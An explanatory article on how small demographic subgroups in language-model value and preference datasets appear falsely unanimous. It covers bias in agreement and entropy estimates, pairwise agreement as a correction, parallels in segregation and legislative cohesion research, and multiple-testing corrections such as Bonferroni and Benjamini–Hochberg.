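# False consensus from small subgroups in value and preference datasets

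## How agreement within a group is measured in value and preference data

Developers of language models collect people's answers to questions about values and use them to train and test their models. Many datasets now also record who gave each answer, so researchers can sort the answers by country, age, religion, income and other attributes. The resulting groups are often very small, and they tend to look unanimous even when the wider community is divided.

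A survey question about paying bills has three possible answers: people worry about it a lot, a little or not at all. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) reports shares of 34%, 40% and 26% for these answers, using data from the American Trends Panel, the Pew Research Center's standing panel of US adults. If 1,000 people answered in those proportions, 340 would worry a lot, 400 a little and 260 not at all, which is not a consensus.

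Splitting the 1,000 respondents by sex gives two groups of about 500. Adding six age bands makes 12 groups averaging 83 people, adding eight categories of religion makes 96 groups of about ten, and adding ten income brackets makes 960 groups, nearly one per respondent. If people fell into the 960 groups at random, 57% of the non-empty groups would contain exactly one person. Adding four levels of education would raise that figure to 88%. A group of one always shows complete agreement, but the splitting doesn't change how much the 1,000 people disagree.

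### The data and what developers do with it

One source of data is value surveys, in which interviewers ask a sample of people in each country the same questions about topics such as religion, trust and immigration, and record each person's background. The World Values Survey has done this in waves since 1981, in over 120 countries. National samples are modest. *ACE-Align* (2026) lists 1,000 usable respondents for Chile and 1,200 for the Philippines in the seventh wave.

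Zhao, Mondal and colleagues (2024) turned that survey wave into a dataset for language models, *WORLDVALUESBENCH*. Each of its 21 million examples, drawn from about 93,000 people, pairs a person's attributes and a question with that person's answer. A developer can fine-tune a model on these examples, training it further to predict answers from attributes, or hold them back as a test. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) did both with the survey's Singapore sample in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* They treated the most popular answer in each subgroup as correct, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, without fine-tuning, picked it 57.4% of the time.

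Preference comparisons come from people who read two or more chatbot responses to the same prompt and choose the one they like best. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Each response gets one score. If half the raters firmly prefer response A and the other half firmly prefer B, the two scores come out equal, as they would if every rater were indifferent.

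Comparisons also help developers rank finished models and write rules for them. OpenAI gathered input from over 1,000 people worldwide and revised its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. For *CoVal* (2026), another OpenAI project, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues collected preferences over responses and the values behind them, and used the results to compare models in the GPT-5 family.

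In safety rating tasks, a rater reads a chatbot conversation and marks the last response as safe, unsafe or unsure. Each conversation usually has three to five raters, or only one, and the majority answer becomes the "gold" label that developers measure a model against.

### Why researchers split the data

In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) measured how often individual annotators agreed with the majority label on eight labelling tasks. On the task of spotting disgust in text, 27 of the 82 annotators had very low agreement with the majority. On a sentiment task, the average agreement score was significantly higher for White annotators (0.42) than for Black annotators (0.37), but the gaps by gender and politics were not significant. Prabhakaran and colleagues urged dataset builders to release every annotator's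 labels and, where responsible, the annotators' demographic details.

In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to national averages. They argue that an instruction such as "answer like a Japanese person" ignores how much people within a country differ, and they replace the national label with detailed demographic profiles.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives the best argument for splitting results by group. If 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size choose option A, the average is 50%. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second is wrong about each by 60 percentage points but still matches the average exactly, so no test against the average can detect the error.

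Those groups are hypothetical, and real ones are usually less opposed, but they still differ. On the question about bills, people who earn $100,000 or more answer 12%, 43% and 45%, so 22% of them would have to change their answer to match the country as a whole. Rennard and Xypolopoulos also found that the differences between groups are not all noise. After allowing for the extra noise in small groups, they found that groups whose members share three attributes are 2.5 times as distinctive as groups whose members share one, measured by squared distance from the population's answers.

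Model rankings can also hide disagreement. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) uses HUMAINE, a leaderboard that keeps its voters' demographic details, and finds that a model's rank within an age group differs from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares crowdworkers with screened experts who judged the same pairs of responses. The two pools disagreed substantially about individual pairs but ranked six models identically. This was partly luck, because so few models were ranked. With ten models, the same level of disagreement would have changed the order with probability 0.86.

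There are good reasons to disaggregate, but each split divides the same people into smaller groups. One wave of the Pew panel contains roughly thirty Black Republicans. In Tan and colleagues' sample of 2,012 Singaporeans, splitting by sex and ethnicity alone produces groups as small as four people, and they discard every group under 30. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a dataset can have all the demographic fields one might want and still have too few people at the intersections of those fields.

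### Two questions about agreement

A *profile* is a full combination of attributes, such as a Buddhist woman aged 35 to 44 on a middle income in Singapore. A *cell* is the set of respondents who share one combination of attributes, together with their answers to one question or item. A *singleton* is a cell with exactly one respondent. *Observed agreement* is the agreement an analyst computes directly from the people sampled in a cell. *Consensus* means that a large share of the population the cell represents would give the same answer.

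Researchers often conflate the last two questions, which are whether these respondents agreed and whether the people they represent would agree. The respondents' answers settle the first question but are only evidence about the second, which concerns people nobody interviewed. For a jury of three, only the first question matters, because the jurors do not represent a larger group of jurors. But a developer who trains a model to answer as middle-income Buddhist women in Singapore needs an answer to the second. Zhao and colleagues warn that one participant's values may not represent any group the participant belongs to.

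Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, collected 40 safety ratings for each of 990 conversations instead of the usual handful. On about a quarter of the conversations, the raters split almost evenly, with 15 to 25 votes on either side. Three to five raters could easily have missed this split, and a unanimous label from them would have been misleading about everyone else's views.

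### Four measures on one table

Suppose four people, A to D, share a profile and answer three questions about what worries them. Each row below is a cell. The last row shows the first cell as it would be if only A had taken part.

| Worry about | A | B | C | D | Share of most popular answer | Entropy | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying bills | a lot | a lot | a lot | a little | 75% | 0.56 | 50% |
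| Losing a job | a lot | a little | a little | not at all | 50% | 1.04 | 17% |
| Medical costs | not at all | not at all | not at all | not at all | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Paying bills, A alone | a lot | – | – | – | 100% | 0 | undefined |

The *share of the most popular answer* does not reflect how responses divide among the remaining answers, so a cell split 50–50 between two answers scores the same as the row on losing a job, where responses are split among three.

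*Shannon entropy*, H = −Σ p ln p, measures how evenly answers are spread across the options. Here p is the share of each answer, and the sum runs over every answer given. H is zero when everyone gives the same answer. With three options, it peaks at ln 3, about 1.10, when the answers divide equally. Some authors use base-2 logarithms, which make every value about 1.44 times larger. Zhu and colleagues use entropy as their test of consensus. They cite a survey question with H = 1.09 as an example of near-uniform answers, and report that nearly half of the questions put to Americans in the World Values Survey have an entropy above 1.0.

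*Pairwise agreement* is the probability that two different members of the group give the same answer. If n people answer and k of them choose a given option, it equals Σ k(k − 1) / [n(n − 1)], summed over the options. On paying bills, the four people form six pairs, and the three who worry a lot form three matching pairs, so pairwise agreement is 50%. *Sparse Probability of Agreement* (Nørregaard and Derczynski, 2022) gives a larger example, in which 11 annotators split five, three, two and one among four categories. Of the 55 possible pairs, 14 match, which is about 25%, although the most popular category has 45% of the votes. Pairwise agreement and the most popular answer's share of the votes are on different scales, so a threshold for one makes no sense for the other.

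Neither measure accounts for agreement by chance. In a document where hardly any words need redacting, two people can agree almost perfectly by marking everything as safe without reading it. *RedactionBench* (2026) therefore uses *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means that raters disagree systematically.

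Alpha belongs to a set of items, so it takes the table's first three rows together. The proportions of pairs that disagree are 50%, 83% and 0%, for an average of 44%. To find the disagreement expected by chance, pool all 12 answers: four "a lot", three "a little" and five "not at all". Two answers drawn from this pool differ 71% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.444/0.712, or 0.38. (This version treats any two different answers as equally far apart; others count "a lot" as closer to "a little" than to "not at all".)

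Because alpha corrects for chance, a community that gives the same answer to nearly every question about values may have a very strong consensus and an alpha near zero. If 11 of the 12 answers were instead "not at all" and one were "a lot", average pairwise agreement would be 83%, but two answers from the pool would also match 83% of the time, so alpha would be exactly zero. Alpha measures whether raters tell items apart in the same way, which is usually what one wants to know for safety ratings.

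What about the group of one? The share of the most popular answer is 100% and entropy is zero, the best possible score on both. Pairwise agreement is zero divided by zero, because one person forms no pairs, and Nørregaard and Derczynski accordingly leave it undefined. Alpha is undefined too. *Rating Roulette* (2025) describes it as a coefficient for two or more raters, and the formula in *RedactionBench* counts only items that at least two people rated. The choice of measure thus settles whether a singleton enters the results as perfect agreement or drops out of them. (In cells of two or three people all four measures exist, but the first two still lean towards agreement.)

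Excluding items with only one label is more honest, but it can remove most of a dataset. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a preference dataset in which most comparisons have a single labeler. Because the paper estimates disagreement, it could use only the small part of the dataset with two or more labels per comparison.

### People and items

If one rater judges 350 conversations, the ratings are good evidence about that rater but contain no information about how the rater's neighbours would judge the same conversations. Collecting more ratings from the same rater would not change this.

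Large counts of ratings are often used in place of counts of people. The hate-speech dataset that Prabhakaran and colleagues examined contains 86,529 annotations by 18 annotators, around 4,800 each. Dividing those 18 people by race, gender and politics would quickly produce groups of one person, each with thousands of ratings.

Tan and colleagues report both the number of respondents in each subgroup and the number of samples it contributes to the dataset, where a sample is one question with the subgroup's most popular answer. The 1,088 women in the survey contribute 214 samples, as do the 160 people aged 16 to 24. A subgroup's share of the training data therefore shows how many questions it covers, but almost nothing about how many people chose each answer.

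Leaderboard votes also need careful interpretation because they are spread across many pairs of models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) lists 1,392 HUMAINE votes for one ethnic group in an analysis of 15 models. Fifteen models make 105 possible pairs, so each pair has about 13 votes on average, and some of those may come from the same person. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces a preference dataset in which the median annotator completed 26 conversations and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Only those overlapping judgments allow a direct comparison between people, and ten people are still few once an analyst divides them by country and age.

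A subgroup of one makes that rater's view look more settled than it is. In Aroyo and colleagues' study, 19 raters rated conversations in both rounds, which were four months apart. Eleven of them contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times.

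## The arithmetic that makes small cells look unanimous

Suppose that half of the people who share a profile would give answer A to a survey question, 30% would give answer B and 20% would give answer C. A survey that reaches only a few of them may still find them unanimous. If it picks n people independently and at random, all of them give answer A with probability 0.5ⁿ, answer B with probability 0.3ⁿ and answer C with probability 0.2ⁿ. The chance of unanimity is the sum of the three, or Σ pⁿ for any set of true shares p.

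The table shows this chance for cells of different sizes. The last three columns show measures computed directly from the respondents' answers, averaged over many repeated samples.

| People in the cell | Chance that all agree | Share of most popular answer | Sum of squared shares | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
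| 5 | 0.034 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Whole population | 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 1.03 |

Two people from this divided population agree 38% of the time, three all agree 16% of the time, and ten all agree one time in a thousand. These figures assume that respondents answer independently. Two members of one household would probably agree more than 38% of the time, so surveys that interview people in clusters may produce even more chance agreement.

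The effect is large in a finely divided dataset. In the random split of 1,000 people into 960 profiles, singletons made up 57% of the non-empty cells. If all 1,000 people answer the question about paying bills, about 68% of the non-empty cells will be unanimous, because many of the pairs and trios also agree by chance. The profiles are unrelated to the answers.

Unanimity is still evidence of consensus, and the evidence gets stronger quickly as cells grow. Suppose that in a second population 90% of people give the same answer and the other two answers get 5% each. A pair from this population is unanimous 81.5% of the time, only about twice as often as a pair from the divided population. A group of five is unanimous 17 times as often, and a group of ten about 350 times as often. A cell of one person is always unanimous in both populations, so its agreement doesn't favour either.

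### Why the plug-in estimate is too high

A natural measure of agreement in a population is the probability, S, that two people drawn at random give the same answer. It equals the sum of the squared shares, Σ p², which is 0.38 in the example. A *plug-in estimate* uses the sample shares in place of the true ones. The plug-in estimate of S is Q = Σ (k/n)², where k is the number of the n respondents who choose each option.

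To see why Q comes out too high, put the respondents' names in a hat, draw one, put it back and draw again. Q is the probability that the two draws give the same answer. With probability 1/n, both draws produce the same name, and people always agree with themselves. Otherwise the draws produce two different people, who agree with probability S. The expected value of Q is therefore

1/n + (1 − 1/n)S = S + (1 − S)/n.

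For a pair from the divided population, this is 0.38 + 0.62/2 = 0.69.

The excess, (1 − S)/n, is zero if everyone in the population agrees and largest when opinion is most divided. As a result, small cells also understate the differences between groups. If one profile has a true agreement of 0.90 and another 0.38, the true gap is 0.52, but the average gap measured from cells of two people is only 0.26. For cells of n people, the average gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 1/n, which is zero when each cell has one person.

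In *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations*, Klugmann and Kondermann (2025) prove a matching result for labelling tasks. They define the ambiguity of an item as the probability that an annotator either finds it unsolvable or gives a different answer from a second annotator who can solve it. If nobody uses the "can't solve" option, ambiguity is 1 − S, and the plug-in estimate falls short of it by (1 − S)/n on average. The shortfall shrinks with each extra annotator but is zero only if the whole population would give the same answer.

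The plug-in estimate of ambiguity is too low on average, but a single sample can give one that is too high. If three people happen to give three different answers, the plug-in ambiguity is 0.67, above the true 0.62 in the example. Averaging over thousands of small cells evens out this random variation but does not remove the bias.

Preference comparisons have the same bias. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, code a choice between two responses as +1 or −1, so an average choice μ of zero means an even split. To tell firmly opposed camps from indifferent raters, Saravanan and colleagues define persistent disagreement as the variance between people's own average choices. They estimate it in two steps:

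- They ask some raters the same question twice and average the products of the paired answers, which estimates the mean square of people's own averages.
- They subtract the square of μ, estimated from n anonymous votes.

The square of a noisy average is too large on average, so the estimate of persistent disagreement is too low, by an average of exactly (1 − μ²)/n. With two anonymous votes from an evenly split population, the estimate is too low by 0.5 on average, and the true value cannot exceed 1. This is the same error as before but twice as large, because S = (1 + μ²)/2 when there are two options.

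### Counting only pairs of different people

The remedy is to leave out the cases in which people match themselves. Pairwise agreement does this, and an analyst can compute it from the plug-in estimate:

pairwise agreement = (nQ − 1)/(n − 1).

Any two different respondents match with probability S, so the expected value of this estimate is exactly S for every n above 1. With three people from the divided population, all three agree 16% of the time, which gives an estimate of 1. Exactly two agree 66% of the time, which gives 1/3, and no two agree 18% of the time, which gives 0. The average, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.38, which equals S for this population.

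Pairwise agreement is undefined for one person, and no other formula can measure agreement within a profile from a single respondent. In one country, every profile might be unanimous, with half of the profiles answering A, 30% answering B and 20% answering C. In another, every profile might itself be divided 50–30–20. A survey with one respondent per profile would produce the same distribution of answers in both countries. Even thousands of single-respondent profiles therefore provide no information about agreement within profiles.

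An unbiased estimate can still be very inaccurate. The estimate from a single pair is always 0 or 1, never close to 0.38, so a unanimous pair still scores 100% after the correction. The correction becomes useful when an analyst averages over many cells. If 500 profiles have two respondents each and 190 of the pairs agree, average agreement within those profiles is about 38%, give or take four percentage points. That is good evidence against a general consensus within profiles, but an analyst still can't tell which of the 190 unanimous pairs, if any, come from profiles with a real consensus. The average also excludes every profile with only one respondent, and those rarer profiles may be different.

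### Entropy and its corrections

Sample entropy is also biased towards agreement. Entropy is a concave function of the shares, so mixing two sets of answers gives an entropy at least as high as the average of their separate entropies. Sample shares match the population's shares on average, so by Jensen's inequality the average entropy of the samples cannot exceed the entropy of the population.

*Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) gives the classical approximation for the shortfall, (r − 1)/2n, where r is the number of possible answers and n is the number of people. It is accurate when n is large. With three possible answers it equals 1/n, or 0.10 for ten people and 0.50 for two. The actual shortfalls in the example are 0.11 and 0.60.

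Farnia and colleagues find that image generators produce less varied images than real data contains. They suggest this is partly because a finite training set already understates the variety of the world it comes from. To support this, they prove that the expected value of a generalised entropy never falls as the sample grows. The same holds for survey answers, so larger cells look more divided on average, even if the underlying mix of opinions is the same.

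The best-known repair is the *Miller–Madow correction*, which adds the approximate shortfall back to the plug-in entropy. Bastos and Montalvão (2025), in *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation*, set r to m, the number of different answers that occur in the data, so the correction is (m − 1)/2n.

In a unanimous cell m is 1, so the correction is zero and the entropy stays at zero. The correction therefore helps only cells that already show some disagreement. In the example, it raises the average entropy of a pair from 0.43 to 0.58, still far from the true 1.03.

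An analyst could instead use the number of answer options on the questionnaire. With three options, this adds 0.5 to the entropy of every pair and 1.0 to that of every singleton. Singletons from the divided population then come out close to its true entropy, but a singleton from a unanimous population also gets 1.0. The adjustment depends only on the questionnaire and the size of the cell, not on how much people disagree.

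The underlying problem is that some possible answers never appear in the sample. Bastos and Montalvão give an example in which 1,000 draws from a distribution with 1,000 possible outcomes produced only 141 of those outcomes. The 859 missing outcomes had a combined probability of less than 5%, yet they caused most of the error in the entropy estimate. In a survey cell with two respondents and three options, at least one option is always missing.

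To account for outcomes missing from a sample, *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) estimates the probability that the next observation would be something new, scales down the observed shares to make room for it, and then computes an adjusted entropy. McCabe and Huang tested the method on samples of ten from 72 distributions. With more than ten equally likely outcomes, its typical error was 0.49, compared with 1.39 for the plug-in estimate. With ten or fewer, its error was 0.25, compared with 0.33 for the plug-in estimate, and some older methods did as well as SENECA.

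Survey questions with a few options resemble the second case once a cell has ten people, so the gain would be small. In the smallest cells there may be no gain. SENECA needs at least two observations, and McCabe and Huang prove that when all the observations are the same, the estimated probability of an unseen value is zero. SENECA then returns the plug-in entropy, which is also zero.

*Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (Archer, Park and Pillow, 2013) points out that no estimator of entropy is unbiased. The expected value of any statistic computed from n independent answers is a polynomial in the true shares, of degree at most n. S is a polynomial of degree two, so two people are enough to estimate it without bias. Entropy contains logarithms and is not a polynomial of any degree. Bayesian methods can supplement the data with a prior assumption, but the paper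 shows that with very little data, a fixed prior largely determines the answer.

For small cells, pairwise agreement is therefore the safer measure, because it has no bias to correct.

### Splitting by any attribute makes groups look more uniform

Concavity also explains why agreement seems to grow each time an analyst adds an attribute. Suppose an analyst splits n people into subgroups, and subgroup g has n_g members and a plug-in entropy of H_g. The shares in the whole group are the average of the subgroups' shares, weighted by size. It follows that

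Σ (n_g/n) H_g ≤ H,

where H is the plug-in entropy of the whole group. The two sides are equal only if all the subgroups have identical shares, which rarely happens in small samples.

The inequality holds for every attribute, including meaningless ones. Splitting people by religion, by the last digit of their phone number or by drawing lots never raises the weighted average of plug-in entropy and nearly always lowers it. By the same reasoning, splitting never lowers the weighted average of Q.

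The average of the subgroup entropies must be weighted by subgroup size, because an unweighted average can exceed the entropy of the whole group. Suppose all nine people in one subgroup answer A, while the two people in another split between A and B. The entropy of all 11 people together is 0.30. The unweighted average of the two subgroup entropies is 0.35, and the weighted average is 0.13.

Random grouping shows how strong the effect is. Suppose an analyst randomly divides the 1,000 people from the question about bills into cells of equal size. Q is 34% for the whole sample, but it averages 41% in cells of ten, 67% in cells of two and 100% in cells of one. Pairwise agreement averages 34% at every cell size down to two, so an analyst who used it would correctly conclude that random grouping had not created any agreement.

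The approximation for the entropy shortfall also implies that dividing n people at random into G subgroups lowers the average plug-in entropy by about (G − 1)(r − 1)/2n. For 1,000 people and three possible answers, the drop is a negligible 0.001 with two subgroups, but 0.095 with 96 subgroups, or nearly 9% of the original 1.08. Splitting by a real attribute can lower entropy too, so an analyst has to compare the observed drop with the drop from random splits into cells of the same sizes, as a permutation test does.

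Decision trees in machine learning have the same problem. A decision tree repeatedly splits cases by their attributes, such as whether a person is over 50. The usual algorithms choose each split to reduce either the entropy within the resulting branches or 1 − Q, known as *Gini impurity*. If the tree grows until every final branch, or leaf, holds a single case, every leaf is pure and the tree fits its training data without error, even if the labels came from coin tosses. Machine learning researchers therefore check the tree's predictions on new cases rather than take this fit as a sign that it has learned anything.

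A singleton is a leaf with one case, so it can be checked the same way. Dividing the data until each cell holds one respondent makes every cell look unanimous, but it can make predictions worse. Suppose the attributes are unrelated to the answers, and the population is split 50–30–20 among answers A, B and C. A model that predicts each new person's answer from the one respondent who shares their profile will be right 38% of the time, while a model that ignores the profiles and always predicts A will be right 50% of the time.

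The comparison is imperfect because tree algorithms search for the splits that reduce impurity most, whereas a survey analyst may choose the attributes in advance. The bias described here arises even without a search.

### Segregation in small workplaces

Researchers who study segregation ran into this problem long before anyone built value datasets for language models. They often use the *dissimilarity index* to measure how unevenly a minority is spread across workplaces, schools or neighbourhoods. The index is 0 when every unit has the same minority share and 1 when no unit contains both groups.

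Suppose a minority makes up 10% of all workers, and firms hire without regard to minority status. If every firm has ten workers, some will have no minority workers and others two or three, by chance. The expected index across many firms is 0.39. If every firm has one worker, the index is 1, because a one-person firm cannot be mixed. This is the singleton problem again, with firms in place of profiles and group membership in place of answers.

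D’Haultfœuille and Rathelot (2017), in *Measuring segregation on small units*, call this *small-unit bias* and trace the first correction to Winship (1977). Carrington and Troske (1997), in *On Measuring Segregation in Samples with Small Units*, showed that random allocation alone makes small units very uneven. They modified two popular indexes to measure distance from random allocation instead of perfect evenness. *More reliable inference for the dissimilarity index of segregation* adds further bias adjustments and a likelihood ratio test for any systematic segregation.

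D'Haultfœuille and Rathelot worked out how much small units can reveal in principle. In their model, each firm has its own probability p of filling a position with a minority worker, and researchers want to know how p varies between firms. They prove that data from firms with K workers determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᴷ. Data from one-worker firms therefore determine only the average of p, which is the minority's overall share, and contain no information about how p varies.

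Firms with two workers also reveal the variance of p. This is enough to calculate the *co-worker index*, which divides the variance of p by m(1 − m), where m is the minority's overall share. The index has a direct meaning for survey data. Treat each profile as a firm and each answer to a yes-or-no question as a worker's group. The co-worker index then equals

(average S within profiles − S for the whole population) / (1 − S for the whole population).

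It measures how much more people agree with others who share their profile than with people in general. We can estimate this from a dataset with many pairs, but not from any single pair.

Most other segregation indexes depend on more than the first few averages, so data from small firms only narrow each index down to a range. That range can still be useful, and in simulations with firms of nine workers, the estimated range usually shrank to a single value.

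The method assumes that a firm's hires are independent once p is fixed, which may be false if one immigrant worker helps another get a job. D'Haultfœuille and Rathelot designed a test of this assumption, and it passed at every firm size in data on foreigners in small French firms. Simpler estimators had suggested that segregation in these firms depended on their size. With the new method, D'Haultfœuille and Rathelot could not rule out that segregation was unrelated to size, at least among very small firms.

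The uncorrected figures are still right for some purposes. D’Haultfœuille and Rathelot accept that a firm's actual mix of workers may matter more for studying the consequences of segregation. A worker with one colleague does work in a firm where that colleague is everyone else, so the uncorrected figure is the right one for that purpose, as it is for a jury.

### Small parties that look united

The closest precedent comes from the study of legislatures. Since the 1920s, political scientists have measured party unity with the *Rice cohesion score*, the difference between a party's yes and no votes divided by their total. The score is 1 when all the votes are the same and 0 when they split evenly. Studies in several countries found that small parties scored higher than large ones, and scholars often explained this by saying that small parties were more ideologically uniform. That explanation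 is plausible, much like the idea that people of the same age, religion and income think alike.

Desposato (2005), in *Correcting for Small Group Inflation of Roll-Call Cohesion Scores*, showed that small parties would have higher scores even if all legislators behaved in the same way. In his example, each legislator votes yes with probability 0.6, independently of the others. A very large party would divide 60–40 and score 0.20. The expected score is 0.29 for a party of ten and 0.52 for a party of three. (The article prints 0.3 for the very large party and 0.456 for the party of three, but these are slips. Its own formula and table give 0.20 and 0.52.)

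The score is inflated because it is the same whichever side has the majority. A party of three has a majority for no on 35% of votes, even though each member leans towards yes. These votes raise the party's cohesion score, whereas counting them as negative would offset the chance majorities for yes. A party of ten has a majority for no on only 17% of votes, and a large party almost never does.

Desposato tested whether the problem depends on this simple model of voting. He simulated legislators with different probabilities of voting yes, and others who voted according to their position on a political spectrum. He also drew random groups of Democrats from the 96th US House of Representatives and used their real votes. In every case the smaller groups had higher average scores. The real votes are the most convincing test because the small groups were random samples from one party, so they had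 no special unity that could explain their higher scores.

His solution is to "make large parties small". He replaces each party's score with the average score of all the possible samples of r members, so that every party is measured at the same size. He recommends r = 2, which gives the probability that two randomly chosen members voted the same way. This is exactly pairwise agreement. For a party of R members with a Rice score of C on one vote, it equals

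(RC² + R − 2) / [2(R − 1)].

Researchers can therefore correct a score without the original votes if it describes a single vote. But published scores are usually averages over many votes, and squaring such an average gives a result that is too low.

Desposato notes that the corrected scores are higher than a very large party's score would be. In the example, the corrected score averages 0.52 for parties of every size, while a very large party's Rice score is 0.20. The corrected score is an unbiased measure of pairwise agreement, since two members of the party vote together 52% of the time. The Rice score is on a different scale, so the two numbers aren't comparable.

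He then applied the correction to two published findings. Black Democrats in the US House had appeared more cohesive than other Democrats, but they held only 14 to 27 seats in the period studied, while Democrats as a whole averaged more than 200. After the correction, their lead in cohesion fell from 0.13 to 0.11 over Northern Democrats and from 0.20 to 0.15 over Southern Democrats. Both differences remained statistically significant, so small numbers alone did not explain the greater cohesion of Black Democrats.

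The other finding was that in Brazil's Chamber of Deputies between 1987 and 1999, each additional ten members seemed to lower a party's cohesion by 0.014. The correction reduced this to 0.006, which was no longer statistically significant. Part of the drop comes from the change of scale from Rice scores to pairwise agreement. For a large party with a Rice score near 0.85, a difference of 0.10 in that score corresponds to about 0.085 in pairwise agreement. That would account for a drop from 0.014 to about 0.012, so most of the drop comes from removing the inflation. The original evidence that small Brazilian parties are more united than large ones was therefore largely a product of the measure, although 54 observations are too few for the corrected result to prove the claim false.

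The same bias affects comparisons between a group and a part of it. Desposato (2003), in *Comparing Group and Subgroup Cohesion Scores*, examined studies that use cohesion scores to test whether some legislators form a distinct voting bloc. Because a subgroup is smaller than the whole group, its expected score is higher even if its members vote like everyone else. He found that this practically guarantees a significant result when no distinct bloc exists.

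## False findings from searching many subgroups

Small subgroups look too unanimous even when an analyst chooses one in advance and examines only that one. Most analysts examine many subgroups and report the ones that stand out, which creates further errors, even with large subgroups and unbiased measures such as pairwise agreement.

### How the comparisons multiply

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited people from two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities to judge whether AI-generated images were harmful. These categories define 10 groups by one attribute (2 + 3 + 5), 31 by two attributes (2 × 3 + 2 × 5 + 3 × 5) and 30 by all three (2 × 3 × 5), or 71 in total. A quicker way to get the total is to add an "any" option to each attribute, multiply the numbers of options, and subtract one for the combination that is the whole sample (3 × 4 × 6 − 1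 = 71).

Adding attributes quickly increases the number of groups. Two sexes, six age bands, eight religious categories and ten income brackets define 2,078 groups, and adding four education levels raises that to 10,394.

Suppose an analyst tests whether each of 71 groups answers differently from everyone else. For each group, the *null hypothesis* is that it doesn't, and the *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less, so testing a true null hypothesis produces a false positive about one time in 20. If all 71 null hypotheses are true, the analyst should expect about 3.6 false positives (71 × 0.05).

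Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, gives the chance of at least one false positive among m independent tests at threshold α as 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ. For 71 tests at 0.05, that is 97%. This is only a rough guide here because tests on overlapping groups are not independent, but the average of 3.6 false positives does not depend on independence.

Each group is tested on every question, so 71 groups and 200 questions require 14,200 tests. About 710 of these would be significant even if no group differed from the rest on any question. An analyst could write a paper about the most striking of these results and probably think of a plausible explanation for each.

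Real data usually contain some real differences as well. Rastogi and colleagues tested the 41 groups defined by one or two attributes and found significant results for 12, when chance alone would produce about two. Only three remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

### Two corrections, step by step

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, a p-value must be 0.005 or less to count. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which Benjamini and Hochberg introduced in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (1995), is more lenient:

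1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank i a threshold of 0.05 × i/m.
3. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is no larger than its threshold.
4. Declare that result significant, along with every result ranked above it in the list.

The table applies both methods to ten p-values.

| Rank | p-value | Uncorrected (0.05) | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg | Bonferroni (0.005) |
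|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | significant | 0.005 | significant | significant |
| 2 | 0.008 | significant | 0.010 | significant | – |
| 3 | 0.012 | significant | 0.015 | significant | – |
| 4 | 0.021 | significant | 0.020 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.030 | significant | 0.025 | – | – |
| 6 | 0.041 | significant | 0.030 | – | – |
| 7 | 0.09 | – | 0.035 | – | – |
| 8 | 0.2 | – | 0.040 | – | – |
| 9 | 0.5 | – | 0.045 | – | – |
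| 10 | 0.8 | – | 0.050 | – | – |

Uncorrected testing finds six significant results, Benjamini–Hochberg three and Bonferroni one. Under step 3, a p-value can count as significant even if it is above its own threshold. If the second p-value were 0.011 instead of 0.008, it would be above its threshold of 0.010 but would still count, because the third is below its threshold of 0.015.

Bonferroni limits the *familywise error rate*, the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among results declared significant. At a threshold of 0.012, ten tests produce at most 0.12 false positives on average. Three results pass, so the estimated false share is 0.12/3, or 4%. Raising the threshold to 0.021 would admit a fourth result but increase the estimated false share to 0.21/4, just over 5%.

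The 5% is an average over many repetitions of a study. In one study with three findings, the false share can only be zero, one third, two thirds or one. If every null hypothesis is true, any finding is false, and the two error rates are the same.

Benjamini and Hochberg show the practical difference with a trial of two treatments for heart attacks. Of the trial's 15 comparisons of events after treatment, nine were significant without correction, three with the Bonferroni correction, and four with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The fourth was the lower death rate with the new treatment, one of the trial's main conclusions.

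### What overlapping groups do to the guarantees

A Black woman aged 25 belongs to seven of the 71 groups: three defined by one attribute, three by two and one by all three. If the young Black women in a sample happen to give unusual answers, the results for all seven groups shift, so false positives tend to cluster. *False Discovery Rate Control Under General Dependence By Symmetrized Data Aggregation* (2020) notes that dependence can substantially change the variance of the number of false positives. An average of 3.6 false positives per study could come from many studies with one or none and a few with fifteen.

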